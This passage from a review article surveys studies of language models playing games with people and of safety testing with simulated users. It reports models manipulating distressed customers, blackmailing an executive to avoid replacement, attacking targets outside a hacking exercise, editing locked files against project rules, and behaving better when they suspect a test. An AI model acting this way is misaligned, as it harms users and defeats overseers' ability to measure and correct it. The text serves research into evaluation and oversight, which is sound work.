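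To measure targeting, the researchers paired each message that revealed a vulnerability with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They compared how much more often the instruction made the models use the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure. Across nine open-weight models, the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those who were not, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. The models exploited customers slightly less when they said they knew little about the subject than when they said they were knowledgeable, and having nobody to ask made no clear difference.

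Of the 15 models, 14 promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies under any wording of the instruction.

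## Language models that play with people, or are told that they do

Most of those experiments used simulated partners. Researchers have also paired language models with real people in games the models were not specifically trained to play. The model gets the rules as text, so it can learn about its partner only from the game or from a description of the partner.

### Naming figures together

People who keep referring to the same unfamiliar object soon settle on a short name for it, called a convention. Psychologists study this with tangrams, ambiguous figures made from simple geometric shapes. One player, the director, describes a figure, and the other, the matcher, picks it out of a grid. A pair may start with a long description of an outstretched arm and a bent leg, and end with just "ice skater".

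Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether GPT-5 forms such conventions. They paired two people, two copies of GPT-5, or a person and GPT-5. Each pair played 50 rounds, in which each of ten figures came up five times. The players swapped roles each round, and both saw whether the matcher had chosen correctly. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the people, plus some notes on formatting. Nobody told the players whether their partner was a person or GPT-5, and people paired with GPT-5 first waited for a random time, as if the system were finding them another participant.

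| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words per description at the start | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | – | About 30 |

The copies of GPT-5 did badly at first, so they can't simply have started with a shared vocabulary. They improved to 86% by the second time they saw each figure. By the end, they repeated wording from one description to the next about twice as much as people did, but their descriptions hardly got shorter. A language model has access to the exact text of every earlier message, and writing a long message takes it no effort.

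The mixed pairs also improved, but they finished less accurate than pairs of people were at the start. GPT-5 and the human players tended to describe the figures differently. When two people played together, 68% of their descriptions were analogies, such as "the ice skater". When two copies of GPT-5 played together, only 5% were pure analogies, and most of the rest described shapes or mixed the two styles.

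Jones and colleagues also compared each description with the pair's previous description of the same figure. People reused more of the earlier wording if it had led to a correct choice, whoever their partner was. GPT-5 did the same when paired with another copy of itself, but with a human partner, its reuse did not depend significantly on whether the earlier description had worked (p = 0.31).

GPT-5's behaviour therefore seems to have varied with its partner, but this doesn't mean it recognised that the partner was human. Because the players swapped roles, the person had often written the earlier description. GPT-5 may have failed to take up short analogies of a kind it seldom used itself, and in the published examples people do suggest names that it ignores. The study also didn't pair GPT-5 with a different language model, which would show whether it has trouble with people in particular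 or, like the Diplomacy agent DORA, with any partner unlike itself.

The human players may have caused some of the difficulty. They wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, and afterwards 83% of them thought it was an AI.

Two copies of a model don't always succeed at this kind of task. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), Zeng, Li and colleagues had 89 pairs of people and models match pictures of objects without obvious names, with one player as the director throughout. Jones and colleagues report that pairs of models became less accurate over the rounds of that experiment. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) reviews similar failures, including a 2024 test in which five models did not shorten their descriptions or adapt to their partners.

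In other games, models can still learn from an opponent's behaviour. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models beat scripted rock-paper-scissors bots more often than people did. Doing so requires noticing patterns in the bots' moves.

### A more human style

Jones and colleagues then wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They adjusted the prompt in games between two copies of GPT-5 until its descriptions resembled people's. In a second experiment, 142 people played with another person, GPT-5 with the original prompt, or GPT-5 with the new prompt.

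The new prompt made the mixed pairs' descriptions as short as those of two people working together. It also raised accuracy, though the improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The mixed pairs were still much less accurate than pairs of people and reused less of each other's wording.

This result rules out some simple explanations for the gap. Message length no longer differed, and GPT-5 now used about as many analogies as people did. It also reused more of a description if that description had worked, so its failure to do this in the first experiment can't explain the whole gap. People's suspicion that they were playing with an AI is also unlikely to be the main cause, since 59% thought GPT-5 was human under the new prompt, compared with 12% under the original prompt and 84% for real human partners.

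Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in a similar way before they can build on each other's descriptions. Two copies of one model automatically share a way of seeing them. A person may not recognise the figure GPT-5 describes as a "leaping dancer", even if the phrase sounds natural. The experiments don't test this explanation directly. With the new prompt, however, two copies were concise, consistent and highly accurate, and their results gave no sign of the problem that remained with people.

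Training may help more than prompting. Jones and colleagues describe a 2025 study that rewarded models for being understood and for keeping messages short. Those models formed conventions with human listeners, but they always gave the descriptions and never had to interpret a person's.

### Guessing what humans will guess

Researchers can also describe a partner to a model without involving a real partner. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that GPT-4 played differently when they gave it more information about its opponent. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) changed only the description of the opponents in a well-known guessing game.

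Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to two thirds of the average. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others have worked that out too, the best guess is about 22. A player who expects everyone else to reason through $k$ steps should take one step more, and the guess after $k$ steps is

$$g_k = 50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k.$$

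The guesses shrink towards 0, which is the equilibrium. People usually stop after one or two steps, so a player who picks 0 against ordinary people will often lose.

Kim tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 50 times with each description. The prompt told the model that it was playing against "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". These are the median guesses of six of the models:

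| Model | Humans | Other AI models | AI models like you |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Kim's classification, 21 of the 28 models distinguished clearly between human and AI opponents. They typically guessed about 20 against humans. Against other AI models, 12 of them had a median guess of 0, and the other nine had medians between 1 and 15. Most of the remaining seven models were older or smaller.

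No opponent had made a move, so the models were responding only to the label. But a response to a label can be sensible. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the game for money in groups of three. Against other students, their average choice was 29. Suppose a group has $n$ players and the others average $m$. A player's own number $x$ counts towards the average too, so it hits the target exactly when

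$$x = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{(n-1)m + x}{n}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \frac{2(n-1)m}{3n-2}.$$

With $m = 29$, the ideal choice is 16.6 in a group of three and approaches 19.3 as the group grows. Kim's prompt didn't give the number of players, so a guess of about 20 against humans was close to the best available. The models may well have learned this from published experiments, which go back about 30 years.

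A guess of 0 against AIs is harder to justify, because it is best only if the others also guess close to 0. If all 28 models played each other and each picked its average guess from the "other AI models" condition, the overall average would be 8.6 and the target about 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median guess of 9 would be closer to the target than GPT-5's guess of 0. The choice of 0 seems to have been based on the assumption that all AI models play the equilibrium, but many in the study did not.

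### Why this is not a test of self-awareness

Kim calls the difference between guesses "self-awareness", defined as the ability to adapt one's strategy to the type of opponent, and makes clear that this doesn't mean consciousness. The term is still misleading, because a player can guess lower against AIs just by expecting AIs in general to guess low. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students also picked lower numbers against language models than against each other, and it would be odd to call that self-awareness.

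Only the comparison between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" concerns the model itself. Among the 21 models, the median guess fell by an average of 1.15 points between these conditions. The twelve models with a median of 0 couldn't go lower, so this average may understate the difference. But "like you" could simply suggest that the opponents are good at the game.

The classification can also depend on small differences. Two Gemini 2.0 models guessed significantly lower against AIs than against humans, but Kim doesn't count them as self-aware because their guesses rose again for AIs "like you". In one of them, the median rose only from 10 to 10.5.

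Kim concludes that the models consider themselves more rational than people and might therefore discount people's input when working with them. The guesses support the narrower conclusion that the models expected people to stop after a few steps of reasoning in this game, which people usually do. Kim also warns that the results come from a single game and may depend on the wording of the prompt.

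### Dividing points between groups

In the guessing game, knowing what kind of opponent they face helps players win. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the label gave the agent no such advantage. They adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary.

The researchers created 64 agents from GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, and gave each the role of a school student. In one condition, they divided the agents into two groups at random. In the second, they put all 64 in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human, though no real people took part.

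An agent divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. It never gave points to itself. Column 7 treated both recipients equally, and lower columns gave more to the recipient from the agent's own group. In one table, column 7 gave each recipient 12 points, while column 4 gave 15 to the agent's own group and 9 to the other. The researchers used three tables, which differed in how much the other group lost when the agent favoured its own:

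| Cost to the other group | Average column, other group made up of agents | Average column, other group described as human |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the gain | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal to the gain | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half the gain | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose columns averaging between 6.5 and 7.1. Compared with this baseline, they clearly favoured their own group over other agents, especially when the other group lost least as a result. The favouritism grew over repeated trials, but vanished when the agents were told the other group was human. Reversing the order of the columns gave the same pattern, so the agents weren't just picking columns on the left.

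Wang and colleagues think the model learned group favouritism from human writing and separately learned a norm of treating people fairly that the word "human" activates. The agents' restraint depended on believing that the other group was human, and it could fail when they doubted this.

The label removed the bias, but it's less clear that the agents had been siding with AIs as such. They were playing students, and one explained that it wanted to support "my classmate in Group A". They may have been imitating how students would behave in such an experiment, and the mention of humans may have disrupted the role-play. Comparing these results with those for groups explicitly described as AI models would help to separate the explanations.

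### Recognising a partner without a label

In ordinary use, a model often has to work out what kind of partner it has. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* tested whether models could name the family of another model, such as GPT or Claude, from a single reply. On average, they were right 33.8% of the time when the other model was released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% of the time when it was released later. They seem to rely partly on having seen the other model's writing in training.

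Many models correctly recognised over 90% of replies from their own family, but this may be partly because they tend to guess their own family. On a measure that also penalises false alarms, where 1 is perfect, GPT models scored only 0.37 at recognising their own family's maths answers.

The researchers also tested how models behaved when they knew their partner's name. In one experiment, a model explained a maths problem that another had to solve. Telling the explainer the solver's name improved the accuracy of some weaker solvers by up to 10%, apparently because they received more structured explanations. Models also tended to adapt their answers to a judge's preferences when they knew which other model was judging.

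Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, tested whether nine more recent models could each ask questions to tell another copy of themselves from a different model imitating them. Guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77, GPT-5.4 scored 0.55 and Mistral Large scored 0.45. Longer conversations helped strong models. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude judged correctly 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% after three or more. The models mostly asked about identity and style, but many also set maths or logic problems.

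Telling people from machines is a separate skill, which *Inverse Turing Bench* measures. Its 557 pairs of transcripts come from an earlier experiment in which people questioned a human and an AI at the same time. In some conversations, the AI had instructions to act like a shy, nerdy student interested in internet culture. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge picked out the human:

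| Judge | All pairs | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| People in the original experiment | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The two models identified the human almost every time when the AI used its normal style. When the AI played the student, they did only slightly better than chance, and people picked the AI as the human more often than they picked the real human. The persona did not mislead GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in text, which scored 89.4% overall. GPTZero had trouble only with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that both language models always recognised.

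These scores probably overstate how well a model would recognise a person during an ordinary conversation. The questioners were trying to expose the AI, which most users don't do. The judge also compared two transcripts, while a chatbot usually has only one partner. GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77.4% when it had to classify conversations one at a time. The best judges were also newer than the language models that posed as people, and may have seen those models' writing in training.

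Models are worse at recognising people by voice. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models judged recordings of spoken dialogue and were right 45% of the time on average. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, compared with 73% for human judges.

None of these tests measured whether a model treats someone differently after recognising them as human. The experiments with labels show that a model can treat a partner differently when it is sure the partner is human, and the recognition tests show that some models can often recognise a human. Researchers would need to leave out the label and check whether a model's behaviour depends on its own guess about its partner.

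### How people change their play

People also change their play when they know their opponent is an AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes had their 72 students play the guessing game again, this time against ChatGPT and Claude. The students' average choice fell from 29 to 23, and the share who picked 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Most of the 11 students who picked 0 said they expected the models to reason their way to 0, but four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize.

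The students had overestimated their opponents, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which both chose 50. Any lower number wins against two players who choose 50, so the students who picked 0 won anyway. Practice may explain part of the change, because the students always played against each other first. When the researchers left out the one session in which students played the three-player game before the other versions, the fall in the students' average choice was no longer statistically significant.

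Beliefs about AI also affect cooperation. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 3,552 people. Players were less fair, trusting and cooperative when a language model was involved, and they coordinated less well. When people cooperate less with machines than with other people, researchers call it the "machine penalty".

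Conversation can remove the penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. They knew whether their partner was an AI. Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. People who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with GPT-5.2, although this difference was no longer clear in the last games.

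GPT-5.2 was an unusually dependable partner. It began at least nine in ten games by cooperating and was rarely the first to defect, so there was little left to discuss after the first chat. The study had no human pairs who played without chat, so it can't show whether the 49% reflects a machine penalty or just the lack of communication.

People also seem to have used different strategies with the two kinds of partner. With a human partner, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move. An estimated 40% of players used it, compared with none with GPT-5.2. The most common strategy with GPT-5.2 was to always cooperate, which an estimated 40% of players did, compared with 15% with a human. These estimates are uncertain because nearly everyone cooperated most of the time, and a player who always cooperates looks the same as one who would retaliate but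 never has a reason to.

An AI partner can win cooperation without always being generous. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which people exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds, knowing whether it was human. They cooperated with fair agents about as much as with people, and less with agents that were selfish or that nearly always cooperated. This fits Anwar and Georgalos's results, in which GPT-5.2 was friendly but punished defection for longer than people did.

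In an experiment with 1,198 people, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found that participants treated a machine more generously if they knew a person would receive its earnings. More than 160 earlier studies of cooperation with machines differed widely on this point, which may explain some of their conflicting results.

Attitudes also differ between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, people who had taken advantage of a cooperative AI rated their guilt on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, so people in the two countries could treat the same agent quite differently.

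## Safety tests with simulated users

Before people use a model, developers test whether it deceives users, sabotages work or takes dangerous actions. In many of these tests, another language model plays the user. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies and outside evaluators increasingly rely on automated tools such as Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025.

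In a Petri audit, a model called the auditor acts out a scenario from a short description. It writes the user's messages and invents the results when the tested model opens a file, runs a program or sends an email. Another model then reads the transcript and scores the tested model's behaviour.

An automated auditor can hold far more conversations than human testers could, which matters when misbehaviour is rare. Simulation is also safer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unreleased model tested on live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

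A model may detect a safety test from the simulated user's messages, which tend to be longer, politer and more complete than a person's. Other clues include a file that looks made up or a request that is rare in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness includes detecting a test from any of these clues, so it is broader than recognising that the user is a machine.

### How recognition distorts a measured rate

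Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes for real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, only the other 20% can reveal the problem, and the measured rate is 0.2%. In general, let $r$ be the share of tests that the model recognises, $b_T$ its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and $b_R$ its rate in conversations it takes for real. The test then measures

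$$m = r\,b_T + (1-r)\,b_R.$$

With $b_R$ fixed at 1%, the measured rate depends on the other two numbers:

| Tests recognised | Misbehaviour in recognised tests | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% |
| 80% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1% | 1% |
| 80% | 3% | 2.6% |

In 1,000 tests, a developer would expect ten cases of misbehaviour if the model recognised none of the tests, but only two if it recognised 80% of them and behaved well in those. In the second case, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour would be about 14%. Recognition also distorts comparisons between models. If a new version recognised 90% of tests but was otherwise unchanged, its measured rate of misbehaviour would be half that of the old version.

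The last row shows the opposite error, in which a model is more careless when it thinks nothing is at stake. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, warns that careless behaviour may come from a model mistakenly believing it is in a toy environment. The card also describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Astra hard hacking exercises. Internet access seemed to be on by accident, but other models simulated everything Astra could reach. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules excluded it more explicitly.

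Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, as they were. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the test overstates the danger. But models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as some did in 2026 before acting on them. The institute is running more experiments to find out how much this belief affects Astra's behavior.

### Telling tests from real use

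*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, examined how well models can tell tests from real use. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 each played a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. Sonnet 4.5 also served as the auditor. The researchers built their test environment on Petri but copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

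The researchers took examples of real use from logs of their colleagues' work with Claude Code. They then had the auditor act out the same everyday tasks, so that the real and simulated transcripts differed in their surroundings but not in the work. The three Claude models compared a real transcript with a simulated one and picked the one more likely to come from a test. Most scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, scored 62%.

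The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise. The models' explanations often described these situations as more sensitive and higher-stakes than the real logs. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness caused by an unrealistic environment from awareness caused by an unusual task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that awareness in open-weight models depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was.

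An unusual task doesn't necessarily spoil a test. If the model in the invented example also mistook 80% of real conversations of that kind for tests, it would misbehave in only 0.2% of them, and the measured rate would be correct. The distortion arises when how often the model thinks it is being tested differs between tests and real use. However, an agent that worked inside a company for weeks might collect evidence that its surroundings were real, which a short test could not provide.

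The institute found no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Souly and colleagues caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

### Mentioning a test and recognising one

Developers often estimate evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In the institute's scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before acting, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Without reasoning, the rates were 12.7% and 26.5%. But when the researchers asked the models directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising tests.

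The gap between the two measures widened from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, according to the institute's figures cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). The share of tests that the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the share in which it mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who looked only at unprompted mentions would conclude that the tests had become more convincing.

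Asking a model directly may prompt a suspicion that it did not have while it was working. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to signal its suspicion without being asked. They used about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to leave any thoughts about testing out of its written reasoning.

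When told that it belonged to this family, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the instructions also described the conversation as an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The researchers then tried three types of methods that analyze a model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. This was a fairly easy test because the model relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

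Written reasoning may also become less informative as models gain control over it. OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. Among reasoning texts of similar length, GPT-6 Astra followed the instructions in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For now, some new models still mention tests often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, does so significantly more than earlier Anthropic models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

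### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test, and even mention it, without acting any differently. The best-known evidence that models do behave differently when they recognise a test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study in which models managed a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that day, so it could blackmail the executive.

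In one version, the instructions told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and that it should first consider which. Over 500 runs, it gave these answers:

| What Claude Opus 4 concluded | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not given |

The difference is large, but the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random. In runs where the model was inclined to blackmail, it may also have been inclined to call the scenario real. Anthropic adds that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

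The extra instruction also seems to have made the model more cautious. Even if it had blackmailed the executive in every run where it reached no conclusion, the overall rate with the instruction would have been about 30%. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement and in 96% when its goal also conflicted with the company's. Anthropic suggests that models may assume a situation is real unless something prompts them to consider whether it is.

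Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change only a model's belief about whether it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers in a betting task. The bias was much smaller when every prompt began with a sentence saying it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. The design resembles the guessing-game experiment that changed only the description of the opponents. However, telling a model that it is being tested may affect it more than its own suspicion would, and the added sentence could also act as a hint to be careful.

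Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity, a technique called steering. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic weakened internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one linked to fake or suspicious content. With that feature weakened, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. The same feature might also help the model notice that a request is harmful, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model had behaved better only because it was aware of the test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a study in which steering changed how often models complied with harmful requests. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the direction of the effect in that study varied between models.

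Researchers can also edit the reasoning text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews three studies that did this, with conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that such reasoning made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on one safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or removed it in several open-weight models and found little effect on their answers. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since a model has more reason to hide a covert action than an answer to a benchmark question.

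A model's awareness of being tested may affect its behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. The same review describes an experiment in which models learned from documents about how developers design evaluations. The models then scored safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning that they were being tested. Discarding every test in which a model mentions being tested is therefore sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic chose the main cases for its 2026 follow-up to the blackmail study by this method, and said that it was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

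### Replaying real conversations

Developers can reuse what real users wrote instead of inventing a user. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI do this in a method they call simulated deployment. They take conversations from a released model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply. Graders check these replies for misbehaviour, and the researchers use its frequency to forecast how often it will happen after release.

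To measure evaluation awareness, researchers had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify the model's conversations as real use or tests. The copies classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each type of conventional evaluation. In simulated deployment, this rate and two measures based on the model's reasoning were all within 2.6 times their values in real use.

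The conventional evaluations included maths exams and standard coding tasks, which need no simulated user. The copies mostly cited clues such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations they mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or seeking help with schoolwork. Whether a request looks like a test can therefore matter more than whether a person or a machine makes it.

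Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

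For GPT-5.4, though, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. But it beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers mainly blame differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

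Tool calls are hard to replay because their results depend on files and services that have since changed. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the results, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of similar tool calls. A judging model shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked these materials and 49.5% of the time when it had them.

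OpenAI used the method on 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. If both models had behaved perfectly whenever they showed awareness, that would explain a rate of flags about 7% lower for Astra than for Sol, but Astra's rate was 53% lower. OpenAI also found a similar difference in tasks where neither model showed awareness. Neither check covers awareness that doesn't appear in a model's reasoning.

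In simulated deployment, the user's messages are genuine, but the user wrote them to an older model and cannot react to the new one. The method also misses very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the public WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

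### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Real conversations rarely contain the situations that worry evaluators most, such as an opportunity to copy a model's weights, so auditors still have to invent some scenarios. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make these scenarios more convincing. Before each step, their auditor drafts four versions of the next message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use.

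They measured success by showing a copy of the tested model an audit and a real conversation and asking which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half of the time:

| Tested model | Ordinary audit chosen | Refined audit chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

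The audits improved, but the models still recognised most of them. Subject matter explains some of this, because the real conversations were ordinary WildChat chats. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also recreated 50 real coding sessions from their first messages and compared each with its original. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 mistook the recreation for the real session less than 20% of the time, even with either refinement or a more realistic coding environment. In the UK institute's similar test of older models, the best model was 62% accurate, so it made this mistake 38% of the time. Newer models seem harder to fool, although the two studies used different logs and software.

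Running the tested model inside an actual coding program, such as Claude Code, and intercepting its messages makes the environment more realistic. In invented coding scenarios, this raised the share of audits chosen from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Adding refinement raised GPT-5.5's share to 9%.

The models also behaved differently in refined audits. In ordinary audits, Sonnet 4.6 usually refused when the harmful aim was stated openly. It went along more often in refined audits, where the harm was part of routine work for a believable boss, even after identifying the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less in refined audits. Much of its misbehaviour in ordinary ones had consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in extreme situations that the refined audits no longer created. Lower awareness can't explain all of these changes, because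 the scenarios changed too. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing.

Refinement made the auditor stray further from its assigned scenario, especially with GPT-5.5. The researchers found more misbehaviour when they instead used a similar amount of computing for longer audits with several attempts, but the conversations were less realistic. They consider this the better use of computing for current models, which they think rarely game evaluations. Refinement also gives the tested model influence over its own test, which a scheming model could abuse, though the researchers saw no sign of this.

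### Continuing real sessions

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) added invented exchanges to real coding sessions. They took 100 public recordings of programmers working with Claude Code, cut each at a natural point and had an auditor continue the session for up to three exchanges. The auditor steered the session towards one of three temptations, such as a locked file that the tested model needed to edit. The study tested three models in a total of 900 audits.

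A judging model compared a sample of these audits with other real sessions and chose the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. It chose the original sessions 43% of the time, so the continuations were about as convincing as the originals. It chose audits that the same auditor invented from scratch only 29% of the time. In the 900 audits, no tested model said it was in a test, and only five expressed any suspicion.

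The method still revealed misbehaviour. Each model got round the file lock in 87 to 94 of its 100 sessions. When the researchers added a project rule against editing locked files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped, but Kimi K3 broke the rule in 13 sessions.

The evidence on realism is limited despite the 900 audits, because the comparison used only ten source sessions and the judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheaper model than those under test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the tested model judge realism, which is a harder standard. A tested model might also have noticed that Claude had written the earlier replies, but Lim and Neo did not measure this. Lim and Neo's approach suits independent evaluators because it needs no private data, but it depends on public recordings of similar work.

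### Human testers and checks after release

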